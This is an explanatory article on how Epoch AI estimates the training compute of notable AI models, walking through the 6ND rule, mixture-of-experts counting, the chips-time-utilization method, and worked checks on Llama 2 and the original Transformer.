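# How Epoch AI estimates the training compute of notable AI models

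## The database and what its compute figures measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,700 machine learning models going back to the 1950s, and about 38% of the entries include a training compute figure. Some developers publish this figure, but most do not, so Epoch's staff estimate it from the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the chips used and how long they ran.

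### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of setting them. The developer feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with more examples, often trillions of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict what comes next.

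Epoch counts the training data of text models in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For image models the unit is a picture, and for video models it is a clip, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Epoch usually picks the smallest unit that triggers an update of the model. Amounts of data are therefore comparable only within one domain, such as text or images.

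Operations are easier to compare because one floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication, whether the data are pictures or words. The total grows with both the size of the model and the number of tokens, since a larger model takes more operations to process each token. Epoch records the total FLOP for the whole of training. This is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which is the speed that chip makers advertise.

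The totals are so large that they are hard to grasp on their own, so it may help to picture a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second (one petaFLOP/s) nonstop. Three of the Nvidia A100 chips that Meta used for its Llama 2 models come close to that speed at their theoretical peak.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Time at one petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^18 | The original Transformer (Google, 2017) | 2 hours |
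| 8 × 10^21 | ImageGPT, largest version (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 months |
| 8 × 10^23 | Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 25 years |
| 10^25 | A threshold in the EU's AI Act | 320 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 16,000 years |

Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, but the leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch may well have missed a larger one. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

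A count of operations measures only one of the inputs to a model. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) separates two drivers of progress: more compute, and better know-how in designing and training models. Chip factories and power supplies limit the first far more than the second. Two models with equal training compute can differ a good deal in ability if one team had better methods or better data, and the FLOP figure won't show this difference. The figure does help compare the two drivers over time, because anyone who knows how much compute has grown can ask how much of the remaining progress came from know-how.

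### From 123 systems to 3,731

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, made the first well-known attempt at such a comparison. They estimated training compute for about 15 systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They also introduced the two estimation methods that Epoch still uses: counting operations and multiplying chip-time by chip speed.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 milestone systems, drawing partly on three existing collections. Training compute ranged from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in the 1950s to 8 × 10^23 by 2022. It doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. The later rate was nearly half the one Amodei and Hernandez had reported. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier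 study's few data points and to its fitting a single trend where there may have been two, one for ordinary models and one for the very large models that big companies began training around 2015. The choice of models therefore changed the estimated growth rate substantially, which is a good reason to collect data on more of them.

The paper was written by a group that had started as volunteers in 2021 and, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, founded the institute after the paper's success. Seven of them made up Epoch AI's founding team, with Jaime Sevilla as director. Donations pay for most of the institute's work. The largest listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* is $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The same page lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models' training compute Epoch also estimates. Most of the contract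 work described there is on benchmarks and model evaluations. Epoch states that it neither lobbies nor recommends policies. It also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks.

Epoch AI's public data hub held over 800 notable models and over 180 large ones when it opened in 2024. By late November 2026, the documentation gave a total of 3,731 models, of which only 1,128 were marked "notable". Much of the total comes from a wider scope, because since July 2025 the documentation has also covered models that Epoch's staff came across in other research, such as work on biology or algorithmic progress.

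### Which models get in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page sets light conditions for entry to the database. A model needs reliable documentation that it exists and matters to machine learning, a component that learns, and proof that somebody trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies although it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on the same kind of system does not qualify, because it reports no trained model.

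Within the full list Epoch marks three overlapping subsets, and users of the data need to know which one a chart shows.

Epoch counts a model as *notable* if it meets at least one of several criteria. The model may have been the best of its time at a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark. It may have more than a million monthly users, a very large number of citations (the threshold is 5,000 on the inclusion page and 1,000 on other Epoch pages), or clear historical importance. It may also have cost more to train than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can also add a model they judge equally notable.

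*Frontier* models ranked among the top ten by training compute when they were released, according to Epoch AI's main data page, though the field guide says top five. The compute needed to qualify rises as models grow. A model that qualified in 2020 keeps the label even though its compute would be unremarkable now.

*Large-scale* models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. This threshold is fixed, and it becomes easier to exceed every year. Llama 2 70B used about eight times that amount.

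Epoch finds new models through a weekly automated search that uses Google's search interface, and staff add others they notice in news coverage, company releases and benchmark results. Older models came from textbooks, literature reviews, the bibliographies of notable papers and other people's datasets, and anyone can suggest a missing model by email. Major releases should appear within about two weeks, though lesser ones can take months. A new entry may start without a compute figure, which Epoch adds later, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*. A blank field can therefore mean either that nobody outside the company that developed the model can work out the figure or that Epoch hasn't estimated it yet.

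The database's coverage is therefore uneven. In June 2026 it held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. Epoch says its coverage is weaker in specialised fields such as audio generation. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes its count of notable models from the database (50 from the United States and 30 from China in 2025) and warns that a manually curated database is not a census. The report's counts for past years can also change between editions because Epoch keeps adding old models.

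The AI Index is one of several regular users of the database. Our World in Data republishes the figures as interactive charts and colours each model by whether the developer reported its compute or Epoch estimated it. Epoch AI researchers have used the data to study how many models would exceed a legal threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

### What one record holds

*Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, uses Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as its running example. The model's entry first lists the paper's title, authors, date, link and number of citations, along with the organisation and its country. It then gives the training details. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it for one epoch (a single pass through the dataset) on 1,000 A100 chips for 1,728 hours. Other fields cover batch size, power draw and cost.

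The remaining fields describe the record itself. They are the useful ones for judging a compute figure, and three of them matter most.

The *notes* field is free text in which Epoch's staff write down their evidence and arithmetic. For Llama 2 70B it contains two separate calculations. Meta reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours for this model, a GPU-hour being one processor running for one hour. Epoch multiplies that by the chip's peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second and by a utilization of 40%, the share of peak speed achieved in practice:

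1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The other calculation ignores the chips and uses a shortcut, six operations per parameter per token, with the 2 trillion tokens in Meta's training data:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The results differ by about 9%. Epoch chose Llama 2 70B as the example because it is one of the best-documented recent models, and few entries allow a cross-check this good.

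The *estimation method* field shows how the compute figure was obtained. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists the options: reported, operation counting, hardware, cost and benchmarks. An entry can have more than one method. For example, Llama 2 70B has both hardware and operation counting.

Each record has one *confidence* label, which shows how far off its figures for training compute, parameters and dataset size might be. The label ranges from Confident (within a factor of 3) through Likely (a factor of 10) to Speculative (a factor of about 31), and is set by the most uncertain of the three figures, usually compute.

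### Units and the order of preference

Adding up operations involves some conventions. Epoch AI's documentation page on methods, *Estimation*, sets out three.

Epoch counts a fused multiply-add, an instruction that most AI chips use constantly, as two FLOP because it multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Chip makers count it the same way when they state peak speeds, so the convention keeps the two estimation methods consistent. But according to an older Epoch AI tutorial, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some software tools for measuring compute count the same step as one. Anyone who copies a developer's number without checking which convention it uses risks an error of a factor of two.

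Some early systems used only whole-number arithmetic, so Epoch counts their integer operations instead of floating-point operations. This extends the series back to the 1950s, though the figures for those systems measure something slightly different.

Epoch also makes no adjustment for number format, the precision with which a chip stores and multiplies numbers. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, though it is usually much faster. In the tutorial's survey of hardware, the chips in papers from 2021 averaged about 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in the 32-bit format and 3.7 × 10^14 in the 16-bit one, nearly six times as many. Two training runs with identical FLOP totals can therefore require very different amounts of chip-time, so the totals are a poor guide to cost unless the reader also knows the hardware and the format. Epoch's choice is still defensible, since any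 conversion rate between formats would be arguable and many papers never mention the format.

Epoch prefers to record the training compute that a model's developer reports. If the developer doesn't report it, but enough is public about the model's architecture and data, Epoch counts operations. The hardware method comes third because it usually requires an assumption about utilization. Utilization is typically between 30% and 50% in large training runs, but developers often don't report it. When too little is known for any of these methods, Epoch uses weaker evidence, such as the model's benchmark scores compared with those of models whose compute it knows, or a known training budget converted into chip-time.

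## Estimating compute from parameters and training data

The shortcut that gave 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2 70B needs only two published numbers, the model's parameters (N) and its training tokens (D):

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

This 6ND rule is a good approximation for an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For some other designs it can be wrong by a factor of 30, usually because N doesn't reflect how much computation is done on each token.

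### Where the six comes from

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, and the weights are the model's parameters. For each connection between two units, the chip multiplies the incoming value by the weight and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million connections, so it takes about two million floating-point operations (FLOP). In the forward pass, a model with N parameters uses each parameter once to turn a token into a prediction, which takes about 2N FLOP.

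Training also needs a backward pass, which starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. At each layer the chip makes two calculations, each about as large as that layer's forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that training can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, a result used in the calculation for the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, and the two passes together take 6N. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a model for writing code, derives the same figure for each layer.

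Multiplying the compute per token by the number of training tokens, D, gives the total training compute. D counts repeated data, so it equals the number of tokens in the dataset times the number of epochs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) writes the formula as 6 × N × B × S, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of training steps. This version is useful when a paper reports batch size and steps but not total tokens.

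The 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute is an approximation. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla found for Epoch AI that the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer has no layer below it, so its backward pass needs only one of the usual two calculations, and a network with nearly all its weights in that layer has a ratio near 1:1. The ratio can reach 3:1 if the developer updates the weights after every example, because each update takes at least two more operations per parameter, which adds as much work as another forward pass.

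Companies train large models with many layers and update the weights once per batch, which is far from either case. Adam, a common update method, needs about 18 operations per parameter. Llama 2 70B had batches of 4 million tokens, so the two passes took about 24 million operations per parameter between updates, and the update itself added a negligible amount.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla also measured the ratio with a profiler, a software tool that counts operations as a program runs. The results matched their theory only after they removed operations they believed the profiler had counted twice. In related tests, Epoch AI found that profilers count operations correctly in forward passes but make odd errors in backward passes. The measurements are therefore fairly weak evidence, but the ratio doesn't depend much on them because it follows from the algebra of the backward pass.

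### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the tokens before it. The comparisons themselves use no parameters, so N doesn't reflect them, and their cost grows with the length of the text. *CWM* puts the cost for forward and backward passes together at 6 × S × d × L per token, where S is the length of the sequence, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and L is the number of layers. A transformer of standard proportions has about 12 × L × d² parameters outside its vocabulary tables. Dividing one cost by the other gives a simple test:

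attention ÷ (6 × N) ≈ S ÷ (12 × d)

For a model of width 8,192 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention adds about 4% to the 6ND estimate. On sequences of 131,072 tokens it would add 133%, so 6ND would miss more than half of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because their models were wide and their sequences only 1,024 tokens long. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also omits it, because it is typically under 10% of the total for its models.

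A long advertised context window is still poor evidence of a large undercount. The test assumes that every token attends to all earlier tokens, which isn't true of many newer models. The V4 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, accept a million tokens but compress the stored information about earlier ones. A developer may also have trained its model on much shorter sequences than the model accepts.

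Embeddings cause a smaller error, mostly in small models. An embedding table holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, but at the end of the network the model multiplies by a table of the same size to score every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues leave the embeddings out of N, while DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, includes them.

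With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embedding table of a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 39 million parameters, and the rest of the model has 85 million. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the table has only 0.6% of the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that leaving out embeddings produces large, systematic errors for small models.

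The choice of compute formula matters most to researchers who fit trends to small models and extend them to large ones. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent relating compute to a model's error ranges from 0.065 to 0.074 for the same training runs, depending on the formula. The choice makes almost no difference for a single large model in Epoch's database.

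The count should exclude some operations that the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. If they recompute everything, the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, explains that the extra work counts toward hardware utilization (HFU) but not 6ND. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also leaves it out and calls the result "algorithmic FLOPs". This convention is sensible for comparing models because it gives two identical models the same figure even if only one developer recomputed results to save memory. However, 6ND can understate by a quarter the number of operations the chips performed.

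The Cerebras count also includes small steps that 6ND omits, such as 20 operations for each value that passes through an activation function (a simple curve applied between layers). At a width of 2,048, these make up about 0.2% of a layer's arithmetic.

The Chinchilla paper checks 6ND against a more detailed count, which includes embeddings and attention, for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count is between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND estimate. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a more accurate count raised the total by 9%, from 5.76 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty about most models' parameter counts and dataset sizes.

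### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Some designs, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also have shared experts that process every token. Experts that don't process a token add to the model's size but not to the arithmetic for that token. Epoch AI counts only connections in the active experts, so it uses the number of active parameters in the formula.

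Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters in total, of which 10 billion are active for each token, and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Using total parameters would give 6 × 10^24, which is ten times too high because only a tenth of the parameters are active. The active share is much smaller in recent models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active. DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active for V4-Pro, and 284 billion total and 13 billion active for the smaller V4-Flash.

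| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP using active | FLOP using total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 100 billion | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | over 32 trillion | at least 2.5 × 10^24 | at least 5.5 × 10^25 |
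| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10^24 | at least 3.1 × 10^26 |

Counting total instead of active parameters can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Trinity Large's estimated training compute is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP using active parameters, but four times the threshold using total parameters. V4-Pro's pretraining would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek says only that it used "more than 32T", so it's unclear whether pretraining alone crossed the threshold. These figures exclude post-training, which would add more compute.

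### Counting layer by layer

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, while other designs use the same parameters several times. An image model slides a small filter across a picture and applies the same weights at every position, so it has far more connections than parameters. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting two operations per connection as the more reliable rule, with two per parameter (2N) as a shortcut for networks that use each parameter once.

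If a paper reports the cost of a forward pass, Epoch takes that figure and multiplies by three. If it doesn't, Epoch's staff can work through the architecture and add up the cost of each layer. These are some of the formulas they use:

| Layer | Forward FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, N inputs and M outputs | 2 × N × M |
| Convolution, D filters of K × K over an H × W image with C channels, moving S pixels at a time | 2 × K² × C × H × W × D ÷ S² |
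| LSTM (an older design for sequences), N inputs and M outputs | 8 × (N + M) × M |
| Word embedding | 0 |
| Attention with H heads | 2 × H × (W × (2D + N) + L × (D + N) + N × M) |

In the attention formula, W is the size of the input, D is the size of the keys that a head compares, N is the size of the head's output, M is the size of the layer's output, and L is the length of the sequence.

The convolution formula comes from Epoch's older tutorial. The current documentation has H² × W² where the tutorial's table correctly has K² × H × W, as if every filter covered the whole image. The tutorial makes the same error in a worked example, an imaginary network that processes 400 × 400 images with 5 × 5 filters. It gives 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP per image for the convolution, while the table's formula gives 1.6 × 10^8, or 6,400 times less. With the correct figure, the LSTM uses more compute than any other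 part of the network, and total training compute falls from 7.9 × 10^18 to about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. No estimate for a real model depends on this example, but anyone who uses the documentation's formula for a real image model will get a figure that is far too high.

Some new language models also reuse their parameters. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes how Nanbeige 4.2 3B runs its stack of 22 layers twice, which doubles the arithmetic in those layers without adding parameters. 6ND therefore counts only about half of that arithmetic. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies models that run a block of layers forward several times but send the error back through only some of the repetitions. Four forward passes and one backward pass require the same compute as two of each, because a backward pass counts as two forward passes. To estimate compute for such a model, an outsider needs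 to know how many times training ran the block in each direction.

### Checking the 2017 Transformer

Epoch AI demonstrates the layer method on the original Transformer, a translation model trained at Google and described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). The larger of its two main versions has 213 million parameters. Six encoder layers process the source sentence, and six decoder layers generate the translation. Each pair of encoder and decoder layers contains three attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks, which are small fully connected networks.

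Epoch's example puts the cost per token at 2.6 × 10^6 FLOP for an attention block and 1.7 × 10^7 for a feed-forward block. All six pairs together then take 2.5 × 10^8. A final layer that scores a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens adds 6.1 × 10^7, for a total of 3.1 × 10^8. The paper reports 300,000 steps with batches of about 25,000 tokens, and so:

25,000 × 300,000 × 3 × (3.1 × 10^8) ≈ 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP

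The attention figure is too low because Epoch gives each of the 16 heads an input of size 64. In the paper's equations, every head takes the full vector of 1,024 numbers and reduces it to 64. Setting W = 1,024 in Epoch's formula gives 8.5 × 10^6 FLOP for an attention block, more than three times Epoch's figure.

Epoch also calculates the number of parameters from the same description and gets 2.1 × 10^8, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. Epoch counts two embedding tables and a separate output layer, whereas Vaswani and colleagues used one shared table for all three, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The extra tables add almost exactly as many parameters as the narrow attention heads remove.

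| Part of the model (millions, rounded) | Parameters, Epoch | Parameters, corrected | FLOP per token, Epoch | FLOP per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 22 | 75 | 46 | 152 |
| Feed-forward | 101 | 101 | 201 | 201 |
| Embeddings and output layer | 92 | 38 | 61 | 76 |
| Total | 215 | 214 | 309 | 430 |

The errors don't cancel in the FLOP columns. Looking up an embedding costs nothing, so Epoch's surplus tables add parameters without adding operations, and the missing attention work stays missing. The corrected count gives 9.7 × 10^18 FLOP for the whole of training, or 9.3 × 10^18 with Epoch's smaller vocabulary. The 6ND rule gives nearly the same answer from the published parameter count:

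6 × (213 × 10^6) × (25,000 × 300,000) ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. The encoder processes only the source and the decoder only the target, so each token passes through roughly half of the model. Multiplying all the parameters by all 50,000 tokens would roughly double the estimate. The GPT-3 paper adjusts for this in T5, a later Google model with the same two-part structure, by using 3 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. For T5-Large, with 770 million parameters and a trillion tokens, this gives 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, half of what 6ND would give. For the original Transformer, using all the parameters with 25,000 tokens per batch or half of them with 50,000 gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

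Vaswani and colleagues published a much higher figure of their own, 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. They got it from the hardware, eight Nvidia P100 chips running for 3.5 days, at what they took to be a sustained 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip:

8 × 3.5 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

That speed is close to the P100's theoretical peak, so the calculation assumes that the chips spent almost no time waiting for data or for each other. The paper reports that a step took 1.0 second, and the corrected count implies about 3.2 × 10^13 operations per step, or 4 × 10^12 per chip, so the chips ran at about 42% of the assumed speed. Hobbhahn measured a P100 on a range of models and found utilization between 30% and 75% for most of them, so 42% is ordinary. For the smaller Transformer in the same paper, 6ND gives about 1 × 10^18 FLOP and the paper's method gives 3.3 × 10^18, which implies 30%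 of the assumed speed.

The three figures disagree mostly because Epoch's 7 × 10^18 is too low, due to the attention heads, and the paper's 2.3 × 10^19 is too high, since the paper treats a near-peak speed as a sustained one. The best estimate of the arithmetic that training required is about 9.6 × 10^18. Epoch's example is off by less than 30%, which would rarely matter in a database where the best confidence label allows a factor of 3. The false confirmation is more worrying, because matching a published parameter count is a natural way to check a description of an architecture.

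### When the inputs are missing

The token count is often the less certain input. Outsiders can count the parameters of any model whose weights are public, but they can't work out from the weights how many tokens the developer used. Developers also sometimes describe the amount of data too vaguely to narrow it down, and Epoch AI cites "trillions" of data points as an example. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on 15 trillion would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

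A published dataset size doesn't help much if the developer repeated the data an unknown number of times. The original Transformer learned English–German translation from about 4.5 million sentence pairs. At Epoch's assumed average of 20 tokens per sentence, that is 90 million target tokens, but training processed 7.5 billion, so the model saw each pair roughly 80 times. An estimate based on the parameter count and a single pass over the dataset would therefore be roughly 80 times too low. Epoch AI's guide to the database fields reports that 2,377 models have a parameter count, but only 809 have a number of epochs, or passes through the data.

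For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters gives only an upper limit on training compute unless the developer discloses the active number. The active share is between 3% and 5% in the three real models in the table above, but an estimator can't assume the same for an undisclosed design. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP if 3% of the parameters were active and 6 × 10^24 if 10% were.

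These inputs are most often missing for the largest models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It could estimate compute from parameters and data for only seven, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. It rated six of those estimates as high-precision. None of the seven models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

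## Estimating compute from chips, time and utilization

A developer that withholds its parameter and token counts may still disclose which chips it used and for how long. Epoch AI can then estimate training compute with the hardware method:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The first three terms give the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed, and utilization scales that maximum down to the number achieved in training. Utilization is usually the least reliable input, and some recent measurements fall well below the 30% to 50% that Epoch treats as typical.

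### Where the inputs come from

Chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by how long they run. For example, 128 of Google's TPUv3 AI chips running for two days use 256 chip-days. Some papers give the number of chips and days separately, and others give only the product. If a paper gives neither, Epoch's staff look for public information about the training run or compare it with typical runs.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) sometimes work backwards, calculating chip-hours by dividing a model's training compute by the speed its chips achieved. This is reasonable for estimating costs, but chip-hours derived from a compute estimate can't be used as evidence for that estimate. They consider their chip-hour figures accurate to within a factor of 3.

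Peak speed depends on the chip and the number format. If the developer doesn't name the chip, Epoch infers it from the institution and the year. A Google model, for example, probably ran on the TPUs of its time. In its 2022 tutorial, Epoch suggests that if there are no such clues, one can use the average peak speed of the chips in papers from the model's year.

The date also helps Epoch AI infer the number format when it isn't reported. Before 2019 most developers trained in 32-bit numbers (FP32). In mid-2020 PyTorch, a popular software framework, began using 16-bit numbers automatically on chips that supported them. Large companies had a strong incentive to use the faster format anyway, because their training runs were expensive. Epoch AI now uses a language model to fill in the database's number format field, with an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models.

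A wrong guess about the number format can change the compute estimate considerably. The developers of MedBERT, a model of medical records, trained it for a week on one V100, an Nvidia GPU. They didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, which are units for multiplying matrices. Epoch puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 4.

For utilization, Epoch uses the developer's figure if there is one, and otherwise the figures for comparable models from a similar time.

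### ImageGPT

OpenAI wrote in 2020 that it had trained the largest version of ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch's estimate is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Only the chip-time and the chip type come from OpenAI. Epoch assumed the 16-bit format because a large company trained the model in 2020. It chose a utilization of 30%, the low end of its usual range at the time, because the V100 reaches 125 trillion operations per second only if the model suits its tensor cores, which requires, for instance, that some matrix dimensions be multiples of 8.

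A utilization of 50% would raise the estimate to 1.4 × 10^22. An error in the format as large as the one possible for MedBERT would lower it to 2 × 10^21. If OpenAI hadn't named the chip, the tutorial's average 16-bit speed for 2020 would have given 2.7 × 10^22, more than three times Epoch's figure. So the details OpenAI mentioned affect this estimate more than the choice of utilization does.

### Llama 2 70B

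For Llama 2 70B, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 40% utilization, which is close to the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from 6ND. The comparison is a useful check because Meta disclosed the GPU-hours and the number of tokens separately. A large error in either one, or in the peak speed, would probably have made the two estimates differ widely.

The match doesn't show that the hardware method is accurate to within 9%. Any utilization between 30% and 50% would have been a reasonable assumption, and that range gives anything from 5.8 × 10^23 to 9.7 × 10^23. The two methods agree exactly at 43%. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper, also lists GPU-hours for three smaller models, which Meta trained on the same amount of data. Dividing each model's 6ND estimate by the most its chips could have performed gives the utilization it implies:

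| Llama 2 model | A100-hours | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 184,320 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41% |
| 13B | 368,640 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 38% |
| 34B | 1,038,336 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 35% |
| 70B | 1,720,320 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 43% |

So 40% was a good assumption for this family of models, but the highest figure is about a quarter above the lowest, even though the company, chip and data were the same.

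The database entry for Llama 2 70B also lists a utilization of 0.4192, which Epoch AI seems to have calculated from the compute estimate rather than measured. It equals 8.1 × 10^23, which is about halfway between the two estimates, divided by the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed. The value is therefore not evidence for the 40% figure, and it would be a poor basis for choosing another model's utilization.

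### Two kinds of utilization

To calculate model FLOP utilization (MFU), a developer measures how many tokens each chip processes per second, multiplies by the operations that the model requires per token, and divides by the chip's peak speed. Without its attention term, the formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) is:

MFU ≈ tokens per second per chip × 6N ÷ peak FLOP/s

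A reported MFU is calculated from the developer's own operation count. If an estimator multiplies it by chip-time and peak speed, the peak speed cancels out and the result is roughly 6ND again. Comparing this result with a separate 6ND estimate can reveal an error in the running time or the number of tokens, but not a mistake about the operations per token if both calculations contain it.

Reported MFU can be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the MFU reported by Nvidia's training software with readings from counters inside the chips. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54%, while the counters indicated 26%. The software had treated the model's experts as four times as wide as they were, and correcting this reduced the MFU to 18%. A compute estimate based on the reported figure would have been nearly three times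 as high as one based on the corrected figure.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) can be higher than MFU because it also counts the forward-pass work that chips repeat to save memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports that a training step for a model with 175 billion parameters took 18.13 seconds when the chips repeated the whole forward pass and 13.75 seconds when they repeated only a small part of it. The faster version had an MFU of 51.4% and an HFU of 52.8%. Given the step times, the slower version's MFU must have been about 39%, but its HFU was still around 52% because a quarter of the chips' work was repetition.

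Epoch excludes repeated work from its totals, so MFU is the right multiplier. Using HFU for the slower version would overstate training compute by a third. The database has separate fields for MFU and HFU, and Epoch prefers MFU where it's available.

Developers don't always use the labels the same way. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video model with a reported MFU of 26%, although the chips' counters measured 34% utilization. The developers had left repeated work out of their formula. Including it raised their figure to 33%, which Pedersen and colleagues still call MFU. By the usual definition, 26% was the MFU and 33% is an HFU.

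The way attention is counted causes a smaller inconsistency. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a common formula that counts comparisons between all pairs of tokens, although each token in a language model attends only to earlier ones. For its model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, this formula gives 57.9 billion operations per token. Counting only the necessary comparisons gives 51.5 billion, and ignoring attention gives 45.0 billion. The same training speed could therefore appear as an MFU of 40%, 36% or 31%, depending on the formula.

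### Measured utilization

Epoch's 2022 tutorial recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. Its examples from real training runs ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to a reported 62% for a Google system. The recommended figure was lower for large models because developers must split them across many chips, which then spend time waiting for data from each other. Epoch's current range is 30% to 50%, and its midpoint is a third higher than the old default for language models.

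The newer range fits most of the large runs that developers documented from 2022 to 2025, but the two most recent sets of figures in this table are lower:

| Training run or test | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Test of a model with 530 billion parameters | 2022 | 2,240 A100s | 54% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
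| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | about 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | about 32,000 H100s | 39% |
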